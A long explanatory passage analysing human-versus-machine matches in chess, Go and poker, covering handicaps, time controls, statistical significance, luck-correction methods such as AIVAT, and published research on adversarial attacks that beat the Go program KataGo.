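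There were also too few games. Kramnik's two matches make the best comparison, since the person and the program's makers were the same. Fritz averaged 0.50 points per game in 2002, with a standard error of 0.13, and 0.67 in 2006, with a standard error of 0.11. The difference is 0.17, and its standard error is

√(0.13² + 0.11²) ≈ 0.17.

Chance alone could easily produce a change of that size. The 2006 match does show that a program could beat the world champion even when he had studied it, could see its openings and had time to rest. It is therefore better evidence of playing strength than Deep Blue's win, although it was also a six-game match in which one blunder mattered a great deal.

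### Playing with an engine's help

Before the Bonn match, Anatoly Karpov argued that the program should have no opening book or endgame database. Levon Aronian, another leading grandmaster, thought a person had a chance only with a computer of his own. Kramnik had tried this kind of chess in 2002, and said in ChessBase's *Kramnik on Advanced Chess and Fritz* (2002) that it was easier because the player only had to find the right direction and the computer did all the tactical work.

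In 2014, two organisers in California tested whether a grandmaster could still add anything to a chess program's play. The grandmasters faced Stockfish, then the strongest program. Daniel Naroditsky, helped by an older program called Rybka 3, lost 3.5–0.5 in July, according to *Man vs Machine Historical Archive*. Hikaru Nakamura, ranked fifth in the world, lost 3–1 in August. He had Rybka's help in two games and an extra pawn but no help in the other two. He scored half a point in each pair.

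Nakamura's match handicapped both sides. Klein, in *Stockfish Outlasts "Rybkamura"*, reports that Stockfish had no opening book or endgame tablebase. But it ran on a fast eight-core computer, while Rybka ran on a six-year-old laptop and was rated about 200 points lower. An engine rated 200 points lower should score 0.24 points per game, or about 1.4 in six games. The two grandmasters scored one point in the six games they played with Rybka's help. Their knowledge therefore did not visibly improve on what Rybka might have scored alone, though six games were too few to reveal a small gain.

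Nakamura's loss with Rybka's help suggests how such assistance could go wrong. He had closed the position and seemed safe until move 115, when he advanced a pawn and left holes around his king. He said afterwards that he had based the decision on Rybka's analysis. A player adds little by usually deferring to an engine, but overruling it requires knowing when it is wrong.

### What the size of a handicap measures

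In an odds match, the stronger player starts without a pawn or a piece. At knight odds, the engine starts without one of its knights. Gersenson (2015) explains in *Komodo 9 odds matches against GMs* that before chess had Elo ratings, players ranked one another by the handicap they would need against the best.

A handicap can measure a gap in strength that ordinary games cannot. If an engine wins every game, its score gives only a lower limit on how much stronger it is. Even with a score of 99 out of 100, one standard error either side corresponds to an Elo lead of about 680 to 1,720 points. If a handicap brings the score down to 50 out of 100, that range shrinks to 35 points either side of equality. The handicap that produces an even score then measures the gap between the players. Go players use handicap stones in a similar way.

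Converting a missing piece into Elo points is harder. Gersenson gives rough values of 450 points for a particular pawn, 400 to 700 for two pawns, 1,100 for a knight and 2,000 for a queen. The engine Komodo was rated about 3300, so without two pawns it should have played at 2600 or better. But Petr Neuman, a grandmaster rated 2464, scored four points in five games against it at those odds, which implies a rating of about 2220 for Komodo. Five games is a small sample, but the gap is too large to explain by chance alone, and engine ratings are an unreliable guide to results against people.

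Komodo still had trouble with larger handicaps in 2020, when it gave the grandmaster David Smerdon a knight and lost 5–1. Smerdon admits in *Knight Slays Dragon* that he gave the extra piece back almost immediately in the first game. Versions of another engine, Leela Chess Zero, have since done far better. *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025) compares two knight-odds matches against almost identically rated grandmasters. In games with three minutes per player plus two seconds per move, David Navara scored 4.5 out of 6 in March 2024, but Awonder Liang scored only 2 out of 10 that December.

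Taken at face value, those scores imply an improvement of about 430 Elo points in nine months. It came largely from a neural network trained specially for odds games, so Leela hadn't necessarily improved that much at ordinary chess. *Search-contempt* (2025) reports that earlier versions played better at odds when they searched more positions, but only up to a point. Beyond that, they began to play like ordinary engines, which are weaker at odds. A search designed to avoid this gained about 150 Elo points against people online.

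An ordinary engine chooses moves on the assumption that its opponent will find the best reply, so when it is a queen down it evaluates every move as losing. Lichess' *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* likens dropping that assumption to a choice in rock-paper-scissors, where a player who chooses at random cannot be exploited but one who spots an opponent's habits can win more often. The odds versions of Leela avoid exchanges and keep the position complicated until the person makes a mistake. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who tunes these versions, argues in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025) that avoiding exchanges is sound against any opponent, since being behind by 9 to 8 is better than being behind by 5 to 4. On either view, the handicap measures the gap between a program trained for odds games and a person who has usually played few of them.

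### How thinking time changes a handicap

A handicap means little unless the time control is also known. The odds versions of Leela usually move within a second or two however much time they have, because their operators limit how many positions they may search, so only the human player uses the extra time when both sides get more.

| Leela starts without | Time per player | Opponents | Leela's wins, draws and losses |
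|---|---|---|---|
| A knight | 3 minutes + 2 seconds per move | Hikaru Nakamura, May 2025 | 13, 2, 1 |
| A knight | 60 minutes + 30 seconds per move | Joel Benjamin, January 2025 | 1, 5, 2 |
| A rook | Mostly 3 minutes + 2 seconds per move | Grandmasters in the world's top 50, 2025 | 39, 11, 9 |
| A rook | 90 minutes + 30 seconds per move | Players rated 1900 to 2463, November 2025 | 18, 8, 5 |

Nakamura did better than most of his peers. Kaufman (2025) reports in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* that before Nakamura's match, players in the world's top 50 had scored only 4% in 80 games against the same version of the engine. Kaufman thought that a time control of ten minutes plus five seconds per move would have made the match about even for Nakamura.

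Benjamin, who had helped to prepare Deep Blue in 1997, was rated 2473, more than 300 points below the best players in the world. With an hour on his clock, he still beat Leela 4.5–3.5. As in the Deep Blue match, an uneven rule let the machine's operators adjust it during the match. After the first day, they raised Leela's search limit from 20,000 to 30,000 positions per move, and it won more than half of the remaining points. In *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, a discussion with Blass (2025), Kaufman acknowledged that this might have been a coincidence.

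Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) estimates that Leela, giving rook odds, performed about 600 Elo points worse in slow games than in fast ones. In the slow games, Leela scored 22 out of 31 against opponents who played from a chess club in Jerusalem and had an average rating of 2166. That score of 0.71 corresponds to a lead of 155 points, so Leela performed at 2321. In fast games against top grandmasters, it performed at 2909.

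That may be somewhat too high, because many of the Jerusalem players were young and probably stronger than their ratings. Against the titled players there, Leela performed at 2417, which would make the difference about 490 points. Either figure is large enough to change what can be claimed about Leela. In fast chess, it can give a rook to some of the world's best players and win. In slow chess, the same report estimates that a player rated about 2400 with an extra rook would score evenly against Leela, as would one rated about 2600 with an extra knight. By those estimates, the best grandmasters should still win a slow match at knight odds.

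Even one extra second per move can matter. In a public challenge in early 2026, Leela played without its queen while its opponents played without a knight. With three minutes per player and no added time, or similarly fast settings, it scored over 86% in 300 games against strong players. When the organisers added one second per move to the three minutes, its performance fell by more than 100 Elo points, though some opponents had also had practice by then. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that beating the program took more than 70 moves on average, so the extra second added over a minute to a three-minute clock. Only the grandmaster Jeffery Xiong finished ahead, by 20–14. For the next challenge, in which Leela played without both knights, the organisers returned to three minutes with no added time.

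## How far did AlphaGo's wins depend on the clock and on opponents who could not study it?

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more territory. Between October 2015 and May 2017, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui, then Lee Sedol and Ke Jie, and won sixty online games against professionals. The clock made little visible difference to these results, although most of the matches were short. The opponents' lack of access to the program is harder to dismiss, because researchers who could experiment freely on a similar program found a way to beat it almost every time.

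### The fast games against Fan Hui

AlphaGo and Fan Hui played ten games in five days. In the five formal games, each side had one hour and then three 30-second periods of byo-yomi, the overtime used in Go. A player who moves within 30 seconds keeps the period, and a player who uses up all three loses. The five informal games had only the byo-yomi periods. AlphaGo won the formal games 5–0 and the informal games 3–2.

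Only the formal score made the headlines. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) also gives only that score in its abstract and leaves the informal score to the methods section. There was some justification for this, since Fan Hui chose the time controls and both sides had agreed that only the formal games would decide the match. But someone who read only the abstract would not learn that AlphaGo had lost two informal games to him.

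Both losses came in fast games, which might suggest that AlphaGo needed the longer clock. Suppose instead that the clock made no difference, so that any of the ten games was equally likely to be a loss. The chance that the first loss is a fast game is then 5 in 10, and the chance that the second is one too is 4 in 9:

5/10 × 4/9 ≈ 0.22.

Both of AlphaGo's losses would fall in the fast games about 22% of the time by chance alone. Even if it had lost a third fast game and no slow ones, the probability would have been 8%.

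The two series differed in more than the clock. Manning, the referee, records in *AlphaGo v Fan Hui match* that the formal games took place in the mornings and the fast ones in the afternoons, so Fan Hui played every fast game after a slow one. Fatigue should have hurt only him, yet he did better in the afternoons, so his results may understate any harm the fast clock did to AlphaGo. But the afternoon games didn't count, and he may have played more freely in them.

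Fan Hui thought that longer time limits would have helped him. Manning adds that AlphaGo's quick play left Fan Hui less time to think, because players can also think during their opponent's turn. In the first formal game, Fan Hui used his whole hour and reached his last overtime period, while AlphaGo used about 45 minutes. But AlphaGo kept searching during Fan Hui's turns, so longer time limits would have given both sides more time to work out their moves.

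The ten games together suggest a smaller lead than 5–0 does. Silver and colleagues used all ten to place the programs on an Elo scale anchored to Fan Hui's rating of 2,908, which put AlphaGo at 3,140. A player with a 232-point lead is expected to win about 79% of games, and would win five in a row about 31% of the time.

The paper nevertheless describes a program that plays "at the level of the strongest human players". Fan Hui held the second-lowest of nine professional ranks. The match showed that AlphaGo could beat a professional, but Hajin Lee, a Korean professional whom Manning quotes, doubted that it was strong enough to play the best in the world.

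### What extra hardware added

The abstract also combines results from two different versions. AlphaGo won 99.8% of its games against other programs while running on one computer, with 48 processors and 8 graphics chips. The version that beat Fan Hui ran on many computers, with 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips. When the two versions played each other, the larger one won 77% of the games. On the Elo scale, that is a lead of

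D = 400 log₁₀(0.77 / 0.23) ≈ 210 points.

The confidence interval for the win rate runs from 70% to 82%, or from about 150 to 260 points.

Adding graphics chips helped AlphaGo less as their number grew. In tests with two seconds per move, Silver and colleagues found that a second chip raised the one-computer version's rating by 557 points, while going from four chips to eight added only 40. Going from 176 to 280 added 28, too few to distinguish from chance.

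The one-computer version was rated 2,890, which is 18 points below Fan Hui, so a match between them should have been about even. This prediction is rough because the programs earned their ratings mostly by playing each other at a few seconds per move, and only ten games link those ratings to a human's. The additional hardware may still have turned an even match into a clear win, so any account of how well AlphaGo played in 2015 should include the hardware it used.

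### Lee Sedol, the online games and Ke Jie

DeepMind's later versions of AlphaGo were much stronger and used fewer chips. From 2016 they ran on tensor processing units (TPUs), Google's own chips for neural networks. The version called Master played the online games.

| AlphaGo's opponent | Time per player | Chips | AlphaGo's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan Hui, formal games, October 2015 | 1 hour + three 30-second periods | 176 graphics chips | 5–0 |
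| Fan Hui, informal games, October 2015 | Three 30-second periods | 176 graphics chips | 3–2 |
| Lee Sedol, March 2016 | 2 hours + three 60-second periods | 48 TPUs | 4–1 |
| Professionals online, to January 2017 | Mostly 20 or 30 seconds per move | 4 TPUs | 60–0 |
| Ke Jie, May 2017 | 3 hours + five 60-second periods | 4 TPUs | 3–0 |

According to Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016), Lee lost the first game with almost 30 minutes left, so a shortage of time can hardly explain that defeat. He used all of his main time in the other four games. A commentator blamed mistakes in overtime for his loss in game 2, but Lee was also in overtime when he won game 4, his only victory.

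Kirby and jeromie disagreed about whether two hours is too short for a professional's best play in *Have we been duped by AlphaGo?*, a forum discussion after the match. It would help to settle this to do what jeromie proposed, which was to run many games by the same player at different time limits through a strong program and count the blunders. Five games against AlphaGo can't provide that kind of evidence.

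Lee also had very little to study. The article about the Fan Hui match appeared about six weeks before his first game. It included the moves of the five formal games, all of which AlphaGo had won, but not those of the two informal games it had lost. The games also came from a much weaker program. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues report in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that the version Lee faced had larger networks and more training. They give it an Elo rating of 3,739 and the earlier version 3,144, which means the new version should win about 97% of games between them. Kasparov, too, could prepare for his 1997 match only with games from an outdated version of Deep Blue.

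AlphaGo's style had also changed. The British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match* notes that it had played fairly calmly against Fan Hui but started an early fight in the first game against Lee. Lee later said he had underestimated AlphaGo in that game.

Lee may have learned something during the match. A commentator quoted by Google said he tried a few unusual moves near the end of game 3 to find out more about the program. Game 4 repeated the first eleven moves of game 2, and Lee came from behind to win it with a move to which AlphaGo had assigned an extremely low probability. Another commentator thought Lee could now read the program better. But he lost game 5, and one win is too little evidence to tell learning from luck. Afterwards, DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, said there were no concrete plans to release AlphaGo to the public, whereas OpenAI later let anyone play against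 its Dota 2 program.

The 4–1 score is modest evidence by itself. Each of two equally strong players has about a 19% chance of winning at least four games out of five. Master's sixty straight wins are much stronger evidence. A player who wins 95% of games would win sixty in a row only about 5% of the time, so Master probably led its opponents by more than 500 Elo points in fast games.

The chess results with Leela showed that a lead in fast games can shrink by about that much in slow ones. But Leela's operators limited its search, whereas AlphaGo, like its human opponents, could use the extra time. Ke Jie then lost three slow games to AlphaGo, although he had more to study than Lee because the sixty online games were public by then. Three games are a small sample, but together with the online results they make it unlikely that AlphaGo won because of the clock.

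Hardware wasn't responsible for the improvement since 2016 either. On the later paper's scale, Master was rated 4,858 with 4 TPUs, over 1,100 points above the version that beat Lee, which used 48. Silver and colleagues also matched that version against AlphaGo Zero, which was trained entirely on games against itself. Each program had two hours, as in Seoul, and AlphaGo Zero won 100–0 with a twelfth as many chips.

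### Handicap stones

A weaker Go player can receive handicap stones, extra stones placed on the board before the game starts. The single-computer version of AlphaGo gave four stones to three other programs and won 77% of its games against Crazy Stone, 86% against Zen and 99% against Pachi. Under DeepMind's unusual scoring, four stones amounted to three free moves. The stones raised Crazy Stone's Elo rating by 597 points and Pachi's by 458, or about 200 and 150 points per free move. Crazy Stone was the stronger program, so a free move may be worth more at higher levels, and stones don't convert into Elo points at a fixed rate.

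The most useful handicap match with a person took place in Seoul in July 2026, when Shin Jinseo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo, a Go program that anyone can download. Shin received two stones, worth about 17 points. *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), in the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报, reports that he also had five hours per game plus overtime, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and had to stop calculating during his turns. AlphaGo never had to stop calculating during its opponents' turns.

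Shin lost the first game and won the second by 4.5 points. He won the third by 11.5 points, according to 권 (2026) in *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다*. In the second game he used a long, familiar opening sequence to settle much of the board early, leaving KataGo less room to catch up. According to Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026), the organisers chose the stones and the clock to give both sides roughly equal chances.

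A 2–1 result fits that aim, although a three-game match could also end 2–1 if either side had a considerable advantage. The match suggests that the gap between the best person and KataGo was around two stones under those time limits. With equal clocks, Shin would probably have needed more stones. The result doesn't contradict AlphaGo's wins, since Lee and Ke Jie played without a handicap.

### How researchers beat KataGo

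Because KataGo is public, anyone can play it as often as they like. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, used this freedom to train another program, the adversary, whose only purpose was to beat KataGo. They could run KataGo's neural network on any position, but the adversary had no access to the numbers inside it. Training worked as follows:

1. The adversary began with a random network and played many games against a fixed copy of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, so that it would not simply imitate KataGo.
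2. Before each move, it searched ahead and used KataGo's own network to predict the replies.
3. It started against early, weak versions of KataGo. Once it was winning often enough, the researchers gave it a later version or allowed KataGo to search more.

A Go game ends when both players pass. The first adversary won by inducing KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules for computer Go. This worked only when KataGo searched very little or not at all. The researchers blocked it with a rule against passing too early and then trained a new adversary, which discovered what they call the cyclic attack.

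In a cyclic attack, the adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones around a smaller group, then surrounds the ring. KataGo's network underestimates the danger and usually puts its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game. The estimate often drops sharply only one move before the adversary captures the whole ring, when the game is already lost.

Wang and colleagues measure search in these tests in visits, roughly the number of positions KataGo examines before each move. They estimate that at 4,096 visits KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against it at that setting. At ten million visits, which can take more than an hour per move on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. More time therefore helped KataGo but did not remove the weakness.

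People can use the attack too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then, playing without computer help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public Go server. The bot was unconnected with the team. He even won after giving it nine stones, a head start that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Other players have since repeated the attack against several leading Go programs.

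The adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals, but the adversary loses even to amateurs. It never had to learn good Go, only how to bring about one kind of mistake, and an ordinary player who sees a threatened ring will defend it. Elo ratings can't represent this circle of wins because they put every player on a single scale. A win rate of 97.3% would place the adversary more than 600 points above KataGo, but its losses to amateurs would place it far below. The ratings of AlphaGo's versions, which come largely from games between programs, likewise don't show how those versions would fare against an opponent with a trick of this kind.

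### Attempts to repair the weakness

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of the program's training games from positions where a cyclic attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the repaired program, and it won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was the developer's method, after much more training. For the second, they spent nine rounds alternating between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it. The third replaced KataGo's type of neural network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighbouring areas, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They then trained new attackers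 against each defended program.

| Defended program | New attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, by the last attacker from the rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, by a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
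| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, which was new, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then needs to capture one in return, but the rule against repeating an earlier position forbids it. KataGo makes this mistake much less often when it searches more.

More search also helped KataGo against some of the cyclic attacks. The separately trained attacker won only 4% of its games when the researchers raised KataGo's search from 512 to 4,096 visits. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that the attack's win rate against the December 2023 version fell from 65% to 27% at 65,536 visits. The defences therefore made attacks harder and increased the resources they required, but none stopped a determined attacker. A human expert could still carry out several of the attacks by hand.

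Because the vision transformer also failed, Tseng and colleagues consider self-play training a more likely cause than the type of network. A program that only plays opponents like itself may rarely meet a threatened ring, so its training has little chance to correct how it judges them. KataGo's developer had earlier suggested that the usual type of network learns to judge a group's safety from local features, which goes wrong on large rings.

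*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* reports that a more recent design, which combines the two types of network, resists the cyclic adversary better than a network of the usual kind. That is encouraging, but KataGo had also learned to resist the original adversary and then lost to attackers trained against the repaired version. Go Magic's interview with KataGo's developer, *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, still lists circular groups among the things Go programs struggle with.

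### Two meanings of "superhuman"

A system can reasonably be called "superhuman" against opponents who have never seen it if it beats the best players in ordinary games under a stated time control. Master met that standard in 2017. The version that beat Lee probably did too, though five games leave some doubt. The version that beat Fan Hui had not shown that it did. KataGo also meets the standard, and the fact that Shin needed two stones and a generous clock against it supports this.

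Against an opponent who may probe the system freely, the word has to mean that no person can find or learn a reliable way to win. Every version of KataGo that Wang, Tseng and their colleagues attacked failed that test. Nobody knows whether AlphaGo would have failed it, because DeepMind never let outsiders experiment on it. An attack cited by Wang and colleagues offers some indirect evidence. It won 65% of games against a copy of AlphaZero, AlphaGo Zero's successor, when the copy searched 800 positions per move. Master used a similar training method, so it may well have had similar weaknesses.

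Lee and Ke Jie might still have lost if DeepMind had given them a copy of AlphaGo. Professionals and amateurs used KataGo for about three years without anyone exploiting the cyclic weakness, as far as Wang and colleagues know. Finding it took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. A few weeks of practice games would have made AlphaGo's style less surprising but probably would not have uncovered such a flaw. If someone else had already found one and taught Lee to exploit it, the match could have gone very differently.

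Unlimited probing is arguably unfair to the machine, because nobody can play millions of games against a frozen copy of Lee Sedol, and such a search might reveal strange weaknesses in people too. Tseng and colleagues partly avoid this problem by asking whether an attacker can make a program commit losing blunders that a person would not. KataGo fails this test, since beginners can easily be taught to defend a ring. A professional who lost this way would also be unlikely to fall for the same trick the next day, while a fixed copy of KataGo kept losing to it over a thousand games.

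The result would also depend on whether the developer could change the program between games. Tseng and colleagues found it easy to defend against any one known attack, so the developer could stop a challenger from repeating it. The challenger's team could then look for a variation, and the match would partly test which team worked faster.

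## How did poker matches separate skill from luck, and what did their rules leave open?

A strong poker player who gets poor cards can still be losing after thousands of hands. Organisers of matches between people and programs reduced the effect of luck by giving both sides the same cards, and later by estimating the luck in each hand and subtracting it from the score. By 2017, the results left little doubt that a program could beat specialists at two-player poker. The matches did not test much of what professionals do for a living, such as playing tournaments and winning money from weak players.

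All the matches used Texas hold'em. Each player gets two private cards, and up to five shared cards then appear in stages. At each stage a player can fold (give up the hand), call (match the opponent's bet) or raise. Before the deal, one player must make a fixed bet called the big blind. Limit hold'em also fixes the size of later bets, while no-limit hold'em lets players bet all their chips at any time.

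Researchers measure poker winnings in thousandths of a big blind (mbb) per hand. According to *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017), professionals consider 50 mbb per hand a sizable margin, and a player who folded every hand would lose 750 mbb per hand.

### Why a few thousand hands say little

In late 2016, a no-limit program called DeepStack played 44,852 hands against professionals. It won 492 mbb per hand, with a 95% margin of error of 220. That margin is 1.96 standard errors, so the standard error was about 112. Multiplying by the square root of the number of hands gives the standard deviation of a single hand:

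112 × √44,852 ≈ 23,700 mbb, or about 24 big blinds.

The typical swing in one hand was therefore more than 450 times the margin that professionals call sizable. For a lead of 50 mbb to be two standard errors above zero, the players would need about

(2 × 23,700 / 50)² ≈ 900,000 hands.

After 3,000 hands, the standard error would still be about 430 mbb. A poker match can last for weeks and still be too short to show who is stronger, as Deep Blue's six-game match was.

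### Dealing the same cards twice

In the duplicate format, two people play the program in separate rooms, and each gets the cards that the program holds in the other room. Ganzfried (2015) gives an example in *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em*. One person has two aces against the program's two kings and wins $5,000. In the other room, a second person has the kings against the program's aces and loses $10,000. The program won $10,000 with the aces and the human side won only $5,000 with them, so the program played this pair of hands better by $5,000. The first result alone looks like good play by the human side.

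In one session in 2008, Mark Newhouse won $251,500 from the program Polaris while his partner IJay Palansky lost $307,500 to it. Newhouse obviously had much better cards. Adding the two results removes most of that luck and leaves Polaris $56,000 ahead.

Some luck remains, because the betting can develop differently in the two rooms. If one player folds and the other continues with the same cards, the later cards affect only one of the results. Good players also bluff at random, and a bluff may come at the wrong moment.

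### Subtracting luck with AIVAT

A second method, AIVAT, corrects the result of each hand for luck without needing a second room. Suppose that one shared card is still to come. A quarter of the possible cards would help the program, and researchers estimate that it would then win 500 chips on average. With any other card, they estimate that it would lose 100. Before the card appears, the program's position is worth

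¼ × 500 + ¾ × (−100) = 50 chips.

If a helpful card comes, the program has gained 450 chips by luck, so AIVAT subtracts 450 from its final result. If another card comes, AIVAT adds 150. The average correction is

¼ × (−450) + ¾ × 150 = 0.

The corrections would still average zero if the estimates of 500 and −100 were badly wrong, because that requires only the correct probability for each card. Poor estimates remove less luck, but they don't favour either side. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) proves this in general, so players can't raise their expected score by adapting their play to the method.

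AIVAT also corrects for the program's own random choices, since the researchers know their probabilities. It then averages the result over the other private cards the program might have held, because the opponent could not see those cards and would have acted the same way. AIVAT cannot correct for a person's random choices, because nobody knows their probabilities.

In tests with rough estimates, Burch and colleagues used AIVAT to reduce the standard deviation by 68%, so a tenth as many hands gave the same precision. DeepStack's own estimates were better and reduced the margin of error in its match from 220 to 40 mbb, equivalent to playing about 30 times as many hands. One of its opponents, Martin Sturc, won 515 mbb per hand in chips over 3,000 hands, but his AIVAT estimate was a loss of 70 mbb per hand, with a margin of error of 119.

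### Results from Polaris to Pluribus

The table gives each program's margin in mbb per hand. The standard errors for Claudico and Libratus are estimates based on the significance levels their developers reported.

| Match | Game | Hands | Program's margin | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polaris, 2007 | Two-player limit | 3,990 | −10 | Difference not significant |
| Polaris, 2008, Las Vegas sessions | Two-player limit | 4,000 | +25 | — |
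| Claudico, 2015 | Two-player no-limit | 80,000 | −92 | About 50 |
| DeepStack, 2016 | Two-player no-limit | 44,852 | +486, with AIVAT | 20 |
| Libratus, 2017 | Two-player no-limit | 120,000 | +147 | About 40 |
| Pluribus against five people, 2019 | Six-player no-limit | 10,000 | +48, with AIVAT | 25 |
| Five copies of Pluribus against one person, 2019 | Six-player no-limit | 10,000 | +32, with AIVAT | 15 |

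The University of Alberta's *The First Man-Machine Poker Championship* describes the $50,000 match in 2007 between its program Polaris and two professionals, Phil Laak and Ali Eslami. The professionals won two of the four duplicate sessions, lost one and drew one, but finished only $395 ahead. The university points out that one or two hands could account for that margin. It adds on its results page that Polaris may have made slightly better decisions overall.

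Seven players from a poker coaching website played Polaris in the 2008 rematch. *Polaris 2.0 Defeats Stoxpoker Team in Man-Machine Poker Championship Rematch* (Harris, 2008) reports that Polaris won three sessions, lost two and drew one. Michael Bowling, who led the Alberta team, told Ho (*U of A computer wins poker competition*) that there was no question Polaris played at the level of the best humans. The score supports this only weakly, because the organisers counted a session as a draw if the difference was less than 25 mbb per hand, and Polaris's average lead over the four Las Vegas sessions was almost exactly 25 mbb per hand.

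Carnegie Mellon University's Claudico played a duplicate match against four of the best specialists in two-player no-limit poker. Bjorn Li, Doug Polk and Dong Kim finished ahead of it, and Jason Les finished behind. Each of the four players received $10,000 of the $100,000 prize fund, and they divided the other $60,000 according to how far each finished above the lowest of them. Li earned about $44,700 by the formula Ganzfried gives.

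DeepStack's developers recruited 33 professionals from 17 countries through the International Federation of Poker and asked each to play 3,000 hands online within four weeks. Only 11 did. The top three by AIVAT score won prizes of 5,000, 2,500 and 1,250 Canadian dollars. Laak finished sixth, losing an estimated 212 mbb per hand.

Libratus, Carnegie Mellon's successor to Claudico, played Les, Kim and two other specialists for a $200,000 prize fund. Brown and Sandholm report in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* that it beat all four. Each player was guaranteed $20,000, and they shared the other $120,000 under a rule like the one used in 2015. The lower end of the 95% range for Libratus's lead was about 70 mbb, which is still more than a sizable margin. A later Carnegie Mellon University announcement overstated the lead by mistake, giving it as 14.7 big blinds per game instead of per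 hundred hands.

The same two researchers then built Pluribus for six-player games. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* describes two experiments. In the first, Pluribus played against five professionals at a time from a pool of 13. The professionals shared $50,000, each earning between $0.40 and $1.60 per hand depending on their results. In the second, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus. Each received $2,000, and whoever did better received another $2,000.

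### Was Claudico's loss a tie?

The four professionals beat Claudico by 732,713 chips, but the university's announcement, *Pros Rake In More Chips Than Computer Program During Poker Contest* (Spice and Watts, 2015), called the result a "statistical tie" because the lead fell just short of statistical significance. Reporters repeated the phrase, and WESA's *First-Ever Computer Versus Human Poker Competition Ends in Statistical Tie* (2015) added that observers largely saw Claudico's performance as a win for artificial intelligence.

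Ganzfried, one of Claudico's developers, calls the result "a relatively decisive win for the humans" and reports that it was significant at the 90% level but not at the 95% level. If he means the usual two-sided test, equally strong players would produce a lead at least this large, in either direction, between 5% and 10% of the time.

"A probable human win" would have been a fairer description than "tie," which suggests, with little support from the data, that the two sides were about equally good. The best estimate was a human lead of 92 mbb per hand, nearly twice what professionals consider sizable, and the plausible range ran from about zero to nearly 200. The university was right that the match had not settled which side was better by the usual standard, and individual results varied a great deal. Based on scores in The Robot Report, Kim and Li together won about 150 mbb per hand, while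 Polk and Les won only about 33.

The researchers also used a more lenient test when their program was ahead. For Pluribus, Brown and Sandholm used a one-tailed test, which checks only for a win. The program's lead over five people was significant at the 95% level, with a p-value of 0.028. A two-tailed test doubles the p-value to 0.056, which is not significant at that level, so if Claudico's loss was a statistical tie, Pluribus's win was too.

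One-tailed tests are legitimate when researchers only want to know whether a program wins, and the claim that Pluribus wins rests on two experiments. If Pluribus had only been breaking even, the chance of both results being at least this good would be 0.028 × 0.014, or about one in 2,500. This is fairly strong evidence that Pluribus was profitable, though the size of its advantage is uncertain.

### Repairs during the match

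Claudico prepared for a limited set of bet sizes and rounded any other bet to a nearby one. Its figure for the money already at stake could therefore be badly wrong. It once folded a reasonable hand after putting in more than half its chips, because it had rounded its opponent's raise down. Polk considered this its biggest weakness.

Libratus repaired such gaps overnight. Each day, it recorded the bet sizes the professionals used most in the first betting round. It then chose three that were common and far from the sizes it had prepared for, and computed responses that it could add to its strategy by morning. This favoured the machine, because a gap the professionals had found one day might be gone the next.

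But the professionals could also change their approach overnight. Libratus selected its repairs automatically, whereas IBM's programmers decided what to change in Deep Blue. It seems reasonable to treat the repair process as part of the player, as long as any claim about Libratus includes the overnight computation.

Claudico's developers, by contrast, changed their program themselves partway through the match. They stopped it from making very large bets in the final betting round because it often bluffed with the wrong hands. Kim later told Ganzfried that the large bets had been profitable, so the change may have helped the humans.

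### What the professionals could learn

The poker professionals had more chances to study their opponent than Kasparov had in 1997. Those who played Claudico could watch its predecessor play before the match, according to The Robot Report. In 2007, Laak and Eslami had a night to discuss strategy after the first two sessions (Polson, 2007, *Laak, Eslami conquer pokerbot*), and they won both sessions the next day. Elias had helped improve Pluribus by reporting its mistakes, Smithsonian Magazine notes, so he knew it unusually well.

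Most of the programs made little use of what they could have learned about their opponents. Claudico did not track its opponents' strategies, and Pluribus played a fixed strategy throughout. This favoured the humans. Polaris was an exception in 2008, when it changed its strategy to counter each opponent's style. According to Harris, this also made it harder for the players to compare notes.

The prize rules may have limited cooperation. In the Claudico and Libratus matches, a player who shared a discovery could help a colleague earn more of the same prize fund. A player in last place also had little to lose by gambling, since the minimum payment was guaranteed. The Pluribus experiments reduced the incentive to gamble by using AIVAT and not telling the players one another's scores.

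### Speed and fatigue

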